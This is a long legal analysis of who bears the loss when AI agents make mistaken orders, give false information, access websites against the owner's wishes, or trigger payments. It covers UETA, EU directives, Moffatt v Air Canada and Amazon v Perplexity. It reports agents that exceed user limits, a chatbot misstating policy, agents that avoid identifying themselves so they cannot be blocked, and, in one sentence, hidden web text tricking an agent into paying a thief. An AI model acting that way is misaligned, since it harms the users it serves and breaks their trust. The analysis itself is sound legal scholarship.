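The supplier's records may be the best evidence. If its fraud filter flagged the order as unusual and its ordering software ignored the flag, the supplier will struggle to argue that it had no reason to know. The company can also protect itself by having the agent state the purpose of each order. A note reading "monitors for 100 new desks" would make an order for 1,000 look wrong to anyone who read both. Stern and Greenwood give a similar hypothetical in which an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, and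 leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

### A chance to correct the error

Some rules put the loss on a business whose ordering system gives people no chance to catch their mistakes. Under UETA, set out in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the resulting message if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. For example, a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10 could avoid the order if the website had no confirmation page.

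The shopper must promptly tell the shop about the error, not have used or benefited from anything received, and take reasonable steps to return it. The shop cannot remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by showing the shopper the order and asking them to confirm it.

Section 10 also covers security procedures that two parties have agreed to use to detect errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it, the party that complied can avoid the erroneous message. The Act's official comments give an example close to the monitor order, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. In variant (d), the company might be able to avoid the order if the supplier had promised to request confirmation of every order above 500 units and failed to do so. The company would still have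 to show that the error occurred in a transmission between the parties, which is harder when its own agent composed the wrong number.

Article 14 of the 2005 UN Convention on electronic communications resembles the rule for individuals. If a person makes an input error while dealing with another party's automated system, and the system gives them no chance to correct it, they can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. They must give notice as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services. A company can use article 14 when the person who made the error was acting on its behalf.

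The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online sellers to give customers an effective way to find and correct input errors before ordering. Businesses can agree between themselves to drop this duty, and it does not apply to contracts made entirely by email. The Directive leaves what happens when a seller breaches the duty largely to national law. The UK regulations that implemented the Directive let the customer cancel the contract in that case, unless a court orders otherwise.

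The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers additional protection. A seller must make sure that a consumer expressly acknowledges the duty to pay, and an order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the contract does not bind the consumer. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a guest reserved four hotel rooms by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German, and never turned up. The EU Court of Justice held that only the words on the button mattered, however clear the rest of the page might be.

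### When the buyer's own agent makes the error

The drafters of these rules had in mind a person using a seller's system. Commentators disagree about whether UETA also protects someone whose own shopping agent gets the order wrong.

Stern and Greenwood read the section as letting a user reverse a transaction if the user's agent provided no means of preventing or correcting the error, so a customer whose agent bought 100 self-heating mugs instead of one could undo the purchase. They add that a provider could not remove this right with a disclaimer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section in much the same way, and lists confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size as ways for providers to reduce the risk.

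The narrower reading fits the text better, because the error must be "made by the individual" while that individual is dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The shopper did not ask for 100 mugs, and the agent that bought them was working for the shopper. The official comment printed with Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110* (2002), limits the section to transmissions between two people or between an individual and a machine, which excludes a purchase that one program makes from another.

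One could defend the broader reading by arguing that the provider runs the shopping agent, so to the shopper it is another person's electronic agent. But the shopper would then have to notify the provider and return the mugs to it, even though the shop sold them. The broader reading can also be unfair to a careful shop, which may show a complete confirmation page that the shopper's agent clicks through in a fraction of a second. The shop has no control over how somebody else designed that agent.

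A few states use broader wording. Vermont Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2019) includes an error "on the part of the individual", which might extend to an error by the individual's agent. Under a separate rule in Maryland Statutes (2023), a consumer is not bound by an unintended message caused by an "electronic error". PocketLaw's *Electronic error; consumer defenses*, which reproduces the same rule under Virginia's numbering, defines an electronic error as an error in a message that a consumer created using an information processing system with no reasonable method of correction. The definition leaves open whose system it must be. But the rule belongs to a statute on software and other computer information, so it might help with an unwanted download but not with the mugs.

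Article 14 of the Convention is harder to apply to an agent's mistakes, because a natural person must have made the input error. UNCITRAL treats article 8 of the Model Law as the rule for outputs of automated systems and leaves typing errors to article 14. A country that has adopted the Convention without article 8 would therefore normally apply its ordinary law of mistake when an agent gets an order wrong.

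The European rules also permit both readings. If an agent's click counts as the consumer's own, a properly labelled button protects the seller even though no human saw it. If the purpose of the label is to make a human notice the duty to pay, the seller may need some sign that the consumer knew about that duty. The choice between these readings will matter little for many purchases, because EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. That right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates or custom-made goods, so an agent's mistake with those could be expensive.

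The company that ordered the monitors gets little from any of this. It is not a consumer, and no person typed the wrong number.

### False statements

A business can also lose money because its software gives out false information, even if nobody treats the information as an offer. The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

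Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

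The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, made an untrue statement without taking reasonable care to ensure it was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not find that the chatbot had made a refund offer that Moffatt accepted.

That distinction affects who bears the loss. Under the default rule in contract, the company may have to pay for the monitors however carefully it set up its agent. A business accused of negligent misrepresentation can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, for example by testing the chatbot's answers against its policies. The customer must also show reliance and loss, so the business owes nothing under this rule for a false answer that nobody acts on. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision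 that does not bind other courts, but it relies on familiar law.

### Moving the risk by contract

Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it. Two companies that expect their agents to trade with each other would do better to put such a term in the agreement they both sign.

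Under *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), the user of an automated system normally bears the legal effects of its actions, but the parties can choose an exception for an "unexpected outcome". The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes legal reforms, is working on this standard wording with UNCITRAL. The version dated 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the Institute has not approved.

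The draft offers three definitions of that phrase:

- **An action outside the limits in the contract.** If the contract caps each order at 200 units, the order for 1,000 qualifies.
- **An action that the parties could not reasonably expect.** The nature of the system and its agreed purposes are relevant, so this leaves more room for argument.
- **An action that deviates from the limits or objectives set by the user.** The company's instruction to spend no more than £20,000 might be enough, even if the supplier has never seen it.

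The last definition favors the buyer because, unlike Article 8 of the Model Law, it does not protect a supplier that had no reason to know of the mistake. A supplier should insist on seeing the limits before accepting this definition.

The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under the simplest option, the order does not bind the company. Under the second, the order binds the company unless it promptly gives notice that it does not want to be bound. The third lets the company reject or adopt the order, also with prompt notice. The company could be tempted to wait and see whether monitor prices rise before choosing, so the parties should replace "prompt" with a number of hours. The fourth only lets the company object and ask for a joint review, and as drafted, the supplier does not have to release the company from the order.

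Under a separate term, each party promises that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. If the company never programmed the 200-unit cap into its agent, it might avoid the order for 1,000 units but still owe the supplier damages for breaking that promise. The draft calls for the parties to make the two terms consistent but leaves the details to them.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* project runs until March 2027 and is also meant to produce terms for consumer contracts. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was setting up its own expert group on model terms for AI-driven contracts.

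The wording the two companies choose will not bind anyone else. If the supplier has already ordered 1,000 monitors from a manufacturer to fill the company's order, it will still have to pay for them after the company backs out. Such a supplier needs either a very short notice period or a right to recover its costs.

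## What happens when a software agent does something nobody authorised?

"Unauthorised" can describe two different problems with software agents. The agent may go beyond what its user allowed, as when the purchasing agent orders 1,000 monitors although the company wanted 100. Or it may enter a computer system whose owner does not want it there. Each can happen without the other. The supplier presumably welcomed the order for 1,000 monitors, while a shopper who sends an AI assistant to Amazon may get exactly what they asked for even as Amazon tries to block the assistant.

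Contract and agency law govern the limits a user sets on a software agent. A website owner's wishes matter mainly under computer-crime law and the site's terms. Payment law has its own definition of an unauthorised payment.

### How authority works between people

American courts often take their rules on authority from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law published by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, lawyers and academics. If the company employed a purchasing manager instead of using software, the manager would be a legal agent and the company would be the principal.

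The manager has actual authority to place an order if they reasonably believe, from what the company has told or shown them, that the company wants them to place it. If the company said "buy 100, and ask the clerk about anything over £10,000", the manager cannot reasonably believe that it wants them to order 1,000 monitors without asking the clerk.

Under apparent authority, the company is bound if the supplier reasonably believes that the manager has authority and that belief comes from something the company did, such as giving the manager a job title or paying a year of similar invoices. The manager's own assurances are not enough. An internal limit therefore rarely protects a company from an outsider who doesn't know about it. A supplier that knows about the limit cannot reasonably believe that the manager may exceed it, and the same may be true of a supplier that ignores obvious warning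 signs.

If the manager had neither kind of authority, the order does not bind the company unless the company ratifies it, which means accepting it afterwards by words or conduct. The supplier can still sue the manager, because a person who claims to have authority ordinarily promises that they have it. If apparent authority binds the company, the company can claim its loss from the manager.

### The dispute over software

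The Restatement's official commentary says a program cannot be a legal agent, because only a person can be one. It describes programs as instruments of the people who use them, and a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as that of any other instrument, even if the user did not foresee it. The official comments to UETA likewise count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. On this view, the company cannot object that its software exceeded its authority.

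One reason for this view is the company's greater control over the agent. A more practical reason is that software has no money. If the law released the company whenever its agent broke an instruction, the supplier could not claim compensation from the agent as it could from a dishonest manager.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White take the opposing view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Unlike a fax machine, some software chooses whom to write to or what to buy, and they argue that courts should borrow the rules of agency for such software. A contract would bind the user only if it fell within the software's actual or apparent authority, so a supplier that knew of a limit could not hold the user to an order beyond it. Chopra and White think this spreads losses more sensibly than a rule that puts every error on the user, since the other party is sometimes better placed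 to notice the mistake.

In 1999 a working group sent UETA's drafters a memorandum proposing defences for malfunction and lack of authority. The Act contains neither defence, and its section 10 gives only narrow protection against errors. Section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, and leaves the record's legal effect to the surrounding circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

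A supplier could argue that the drafters considered an authority defence and rejected it. The company could answer that section 9 allows one, because "other law" includes agency law. The supplier's argument is stronger because the comments plainly call the software a tool. But legislators leave provisions out for many reasons, so the omission is not strong evidence of what they wanted for language models.

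The comparison with legal agents can also widen a user's responsibility. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) worry about rules that impose liability only on someone who intended a result. If a program has no intentions, its users might escape liability for acts that would make a human liable. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the program by objective standards. A court could presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did, or apply a standard that does not depend on intention, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet that standard and answer for failures.

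Ayres and Balkin write mostly about wrongs such as defamation and copyright infringement, not purchase orders. But their approach suggests a way to handle actual authority, which depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed. A court could ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have thought the company wanted, instead of looking for a belief inside a language model.

That question also applies to the misplaced allow rule. The instruction to buy 100 monitors is much better evidence of what the company wanted than a configuration error is, though the supplier might argue that the company authorised the order because its own settings permitted it. A reasonable employee who finds the stationery cupboard unlocked does not conclude that the company wants them to empty it.

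### Does a hidden approval rule protect the company?

In variant (d), where the supplier's system accepts an order that did not go through the clerk, the two views often lead to the same result.

| What the supplier knew | If the software is a tool | If agency rules apply by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the approval rule, and the order looked normal | The company is bound | The company is bound, through apparent authority |
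| That orders above £10,000 need the clerk's approval | Probably no contract, because the supplier could not take the message as final | No contract, because there was no apparent authority |
| Nothing about the rule, but the order was 25 times the company's largest before | The company is bound unless a rule on mistake helps it | The company may not be bound, because the supplier should have asked |
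| Nothing about the company, which had never dealt with it | The company is bound | Uncertain, because the company may have done nothing to suggest that the agent had authority |

The approval rule does not protect the company if the supplier never saw it and had no reason to suspect a problem. The company gave its agent an account and paid for earlier orders. That is enough for apparent authority if agency rules apply, and if they do not, the order was the company's own.

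A supplier that knew the clerk had to confirm large orders would probably lose on either view. Courts decide whether a message is an offer by asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand it, and a supplier with that knowledge would understand an unconfirmed order as provisional. The agency analogy leads to the same result more directly.

The disagreement matters more for the unusually large order. The English and Singaporean common law of mistake generally protects the company only if the supplier knew of the mistake, whereas apparent authority can fail because it was unreasonable for the supplier to believe the agent was authorised. In those countries, the agency analogy would therefore give the company some of the protection that article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would provide, without new legislation.

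The agency analogy is difficult to apply to a supplier that has never dealt with the company before. Apparent authority has to come from the company's own words or conduct, and this supplier has seen only messages that the software wrote. A court might decide that the company vouched for the agent by giving it a company payment card and an email address on the company's domain. If that were not enough, every business would need to check with a person before accepting a first order from another company's agent, which would remove much of the reason for using one.

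### Does keeping the monitors ratify the order?

Suppose all 1,000 monitors arrive, and an office manager who knows what happened decides to keep them because the company plans to expand anyway. If the manager has the power to make that decision, the company has ratified the order, which now has the same effect as if the company had authorised it from the beginning. Under the Restatement, a company can ratify an order without a formal statement, through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that it consents.

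The company cannot ratify only part of the agent's order, keeping 100 monitors and returning the other 900, because ratification must cover the whole transaction. It can offer to buy 100 under a new contract, and the supplier may well agree to avoid a dispute.

Ratification ordinarily requires knowledge of the important facts. That could be a problem for the supplier if the company's warehouse software scans the pallets and pays the invoice before anyone notices. A principal normally counts as knowing what its legal agents know about their work, but the software is not a legal agent. An automatic payment is therefore weak evidence that the company accepted the order. The supplier's case improves once an employee responsible for purchasing sees the pallets and decides not to check the paperwork, because a company that knows it is missing information can choose to take the risk of ratifying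 without it.

If monitor prices have risen sharply, the company may want to ratify the deal its agent made by mistake. Under the Restatement, it must do so before the supplier withdraws and before circumstances change so much that it would be unfair to hold the supplier to the deal.

If the software is merely a tool, the order was the company's own from the start, so there is nothing to ratify. Keeping the monitors still hurts the company, because a party that discovers a mistake and then carries on as if the contract were good usually loses the right to escape it. In the United States, section 2-606 of the Uniform Commercial Code also treats a buyer as accepting goods if it does anything inconsistent with the seller's ownership, which would normally include putting the monitors on people's desks. A company that wants to contest the order should tell the supplier as soon as it finds out and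 leave the boxes sealed.

### When the owner of the system objects

*Amazon v Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether a website can keep out its customers' software agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional software agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account.

In November 2024, before Comet existed, Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts managed by Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms, and Amazon alleges that Perplexity then broke this agreement. After Comet came out, Amazon tried to block the Assistant and sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop.

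Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in its user-agent string, a short label that identifies the visiting software to a website. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the Assistant. Amazon said it was worried about security and a worse shopping experience. Yona (2026) reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* that Perplexity thought the real concern was advertising, because shoppers who use the Assistant see fewer ads.

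Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

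#### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She considered it a close question, but thought Amazon was likely to win. The users had let the Assistant into their accounts, but The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reports that she concluded their permission did not necessarily amount to Amazon's permission.

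Chesney relied on *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had willingly given it their Facebook passwords. The court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that any access after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop was unauthorised. No court had previously applied that reasoning to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

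The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* reported on 17 March 2026 that two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended the order.

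At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as the user "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Judge John Hinderaker pointed out that Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the law in 1986. He also asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report that Stockopedia carried.

#### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The Supreme Court had interpreted "access" in *Van Buren v United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, so Judge Milan Smith's opinion depended on whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers.

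The court first described how Comet works. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions that the browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon. It decided that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not do so merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Nor could the Assistant be the one accessing Amazon under the Act, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person, which the Assistant is not, however advanced.

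A further reason was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the defendant. The law firm WSGR explains that the Act has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity had violated the Act, its users might have committed a crime by helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress intended that.

The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly and also covers causing someone else's computer to be accessed, but the court thought the claim still depended on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. This is one of the less convincing parts of the opinion, because Perplexity's servers sent the instructions that made the browser click and could reasonably be said to have helped cause what followed.

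Amazon's evidence of urgent harm also failed to persuade the judges. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the court expected users to blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The court also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

#### How far the ruling goes

The opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes the Assistant as a program that "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Its reliance on the user supports the conclusion that the user was in charge, but its reliance on the servers supports Amazon's argument that they were doing much more than monitoring.

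The court's reading of "whoever" does not settle the difficult question of which person was using the tool. The statutory definition includes companies, so Perplexity can be a "whoever" even if its Assistant cannot. The route the data took does not fully settle the question either. Intruders often work through other people's computers, and nobody thinks that excuses them. But the owners of those computers usually haven't asked for the intruders' help, whereas Comet's users had asked for help.

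An agent that runs in a browser on its provider's own servers could therefore get a different result, since those servers would contact the website directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reads the opinion as leaving open the possibility of liability for such agents and for more autonomous ones. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. It also noted that most of that decision concerned authorisation and very little concerned access.

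The opinion gives even less guidance about an agent that enters a system when no user has asked it to. That situation is closer to the break-in over which California has sued OpenAI. The Act requires intentional access, so if neither the user nor the provider intended the agent to enter, a court would have to decide whose intention counts. An agent that tries to enter and fails raises the separate question of attempted computer crime.

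The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence so far. It did not go so far as to treat everything a software agent does as its user's act. It explicitly declined to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions.

Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the March decision "shockingly poor", welcomed the result. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) thinks the appeals court replaced a bad precedent with a better one, though it did not overturn *Power Ventures*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the ruling legally and technically right. It had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position and had explained Comet's design to the court.

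Eric Goldman, an internet law scholar, is more doubtful in comments published with McCarthy's article. He expects courts to examine how much each provider helps its users, and to decide that some have crossed a line that nobody has yet drawn. This could produce inconsistent decisions and high legal costs. Goldman compares the case with one from 2007, in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster arguably should have sued the brokers instead.

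#### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had not deferred to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. It also warned that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", as Bertuzzi reports. The court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

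The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends heavily on how Comet works, so if Amazon proves that the court had an inaccurate account of the design, the question of access may have to be argued again.

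Amazon can also rely on claims that do not require "access" in the federal sense. These include breach of contract, interference with Amazon's contracts with its customers, and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property), an old tort that websites have used against unwanted automated traffic. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not prevent Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service.

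The case of hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, suggests that claims for breach of contract can be worth bringing. In 2022 hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on the federal hacking statute, but the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon used its terms again in September when it blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

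The message also pointed out that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user is also the easiest person to accuse of breaking its rules. Amazon has little reason to sue its shoppers, but it could close their accounts. Goldman worries that if courts enforce such terms strictly, ordinary people will have to check whether each website allows the software they normally use. He also sees why the law might respect a site owner's clearly stated wishes.

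A business customer has more to lose. If the monitor supplier's website terms ban automated ordering, the customer could breach them every time its agent logs in, even if the agent orders exactly 100 monitors and the clerk has approved the purchase.

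## When is a payment started by an agent authorised, and when can it no longer be stopped?

Once the supplier accepts an order, the purchasing agent may be able to pay for it, if it has access to the company's bank account as well as its email. A bank transfer goes through stages much like those of a tool call. The customer sends the bank an instruction, called a payment order, and the bank checks that it came from the customer, decides whether to accept it, and then moves the money. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides payments by agents into similar layers: forming an intention, authorisation and control, and settlement, when the money changes hands.

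Legislators wrote separate rules for most of these stages, so payment law is more exact than contract law about when a proposal becomes an executed action. "Unauthorised" also has a narrower meaning in payment law than in everyday speech. Whether a payment is unauthorised mainly determines whether the bank has to refund its customer, and does not settle what the customer could claim from the provider or the supplier.

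### Personal accounts in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank then bears most of the loss if the consumer reports it quickly.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when the person exceeds their authority, so a parent who lends a child a card and tells them to spend $50 is fully liable if the child spends $500.

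The shopper whose agent bought 100 self-heating mugs is in the same position as the parent if the shopper gave the agent's provider a bank login. If a court instead treated the agent as the shopper's own tool, the shopper would have initiated the transfer and would be no better off. Notifying the bank helps only with later payments, and the bank may struggle to tell the agent's logins from the shopper's. Regulation E also lets consumers stop a recurring payment with three business days' notice, but only if the payments come at fairly regular intervals, which an agent's purchases often don't.

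In November 2026 the bank Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). If an agent only overspends, this adds little to the existing rule. It could matter more if a thief hid text on a web page that tricked the agent into sending the thief money. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the thief got the means of access by fraud, but this thief never had the means of access, so a court would have to decide who initiated the transfer. If the court found that the thief did, the bank's terms could not take away the customer's right to a refund, because federal law does not let consumers waive these rights by contract.

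Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm briefing, says this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. The shopper with the mugs would therefore be better protected with a credit card, and the shop would usually bear the loss.

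### Business payments under article 4A

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs most business transfers. Under it, a payment order can bind a business if it is either authorised or verified. An order is authorised if the business authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. It is verified if it passed a security procedure that the bank and the business had agreed on, such as a code or a call back to a known number. A verified order generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it.

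The bank can rely on verification only if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. The bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders to accept, if it had a reasonable chance to do so. Who bears the loss could therefore depend on whether the customer told the bank in writing about the clerk's £10,000 threshold.

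The customer can also avoid liability for a verified order by proving that it did not come, even indirectly, from anyone the customer had entrusted with payments or anyone who got in through the customer's own systems. This defence is meant for cases where thieves break in on the bank's side. A company that installed the agent and gave it the banking credentials could hardly use it.

In *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth* (2014), a bank offered its customer "dual control", in which one user prepares a transfer and a second must approve it. The customer declined in writing. Thieves then used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 to Cyprus, and a federal appeals court ruled that the customer had to bear the loss. Article 4A treats the procedure a customer chose as reasonable if the customer refused a suitable one and agreed in writing to be bound. A company that switches off dual control so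 that its agent can pay invoices overnight could have to bear a loss for the same reason.

A customer can cancel a payment order if the notice reaches the bank early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. The company's bank accepts the payment order by executing it, ordinarily by sending its own payment order to the next bank. Whether the supplier has accepted the order for monitors makes no difference. Once the bank has accepted, the company can cancel only if the bank agrees or the rules of the payment system allow cancellation without the bank's agreement.

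### Consent in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The payer can consent to a single payment or to a series. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain the same rule. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) explains that people usually consent by authenticating, for example with a PIN or a face scan, even if software chose the goods and filled the basket.

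Under PSD2, a bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears the whole loss only after fraud, gross negligence or a deliberate breach of the security rules. PSD2 has no direct equivalent of the American rule that excludes customers who hand over their means of access from this kind of protection. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that somebody used the right credentials does not always prove that the customer consented. But Coyle cites a UK Financial Ombudsman Service decision suggesting that a customer who gives someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN may have authorised the payments that person then makes.

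For most online payments, banks must use strong customer authentication, which combines two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The resulting code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. In variant (e), where the price rises after the clerk's approval, this check would detect the change that the company's own log missed, although regulators can exempt some secure corporate payment systems.

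#### Revocation and refunds

European law gives the payer less time to revoke a payment order than article 4A does. A payer normally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, even if the bank has not yet moved any money. A payment scheduled for a later date can be revoked until the end of the business day before that date. The deadline is earlier if the payer uses a payment initiation service (a regulated business that starts payments from a customer's account at another firm), because the payer cannot revoke after consenting to the service initiating the payment. The law firm Ashurst asks whether some providers of payment agents would need authorisation as such a service.

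A person who consented to a series of payments can withdraw that consent, and any later payment in the series is then unauthorised.

PSD2 also has a refund rule for some authorised payments, originally useful for things like car hire and direct debits. The payer can recover a payment initiated by or through the payee if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks to ask for the refund. The rule might help someone whose agent paid a shop far too much by card, but it would not help if the agent paid a normal price for the wrong thing or sent a bank transfer directly. Businesses can agree with their banks to exclude the rule.

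#### The rules under revision

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). At the start of November the text still needed a second vote in Parliament, signature and publication. It would apply 21 months after entering into force, so probably not before the autumn of 2028. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes tighter duties on banks to monitor transactions, with refunds depending partly on whether they did so. This could help customers whose bank ignored obviously strange payments by an agent.

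In a consultation that closed on 6 October, the UK Treasury asked how consent, authentication and liability should change for payments by agents, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*. HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* also proposes giving payment initiation services the right to lodge a mandate with a bank for a series of payments. With such a mandate, the bank could at least see the customer's general instruction before the agent starts spending.

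### When the user would have refused

The hardest question is when a payment counts as authorised. It is the subject of *Agentic Payments: When is a payment (un)authorised?* by Nydia Remolina (2026), a law professor in Singapore who works on financial technology. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user has clearly authorised something, but has not specifically authorised any one payment.

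Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" in the banks' favour. In its view, a user who gives credentials to a person or a program is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that the user had withdrawn permission. This is a fair summary of the American position, since the commentary to Regulation E expressly covers people who exceed their authority. Goodwin expects the main disputes to be between users and the providers of their agents.

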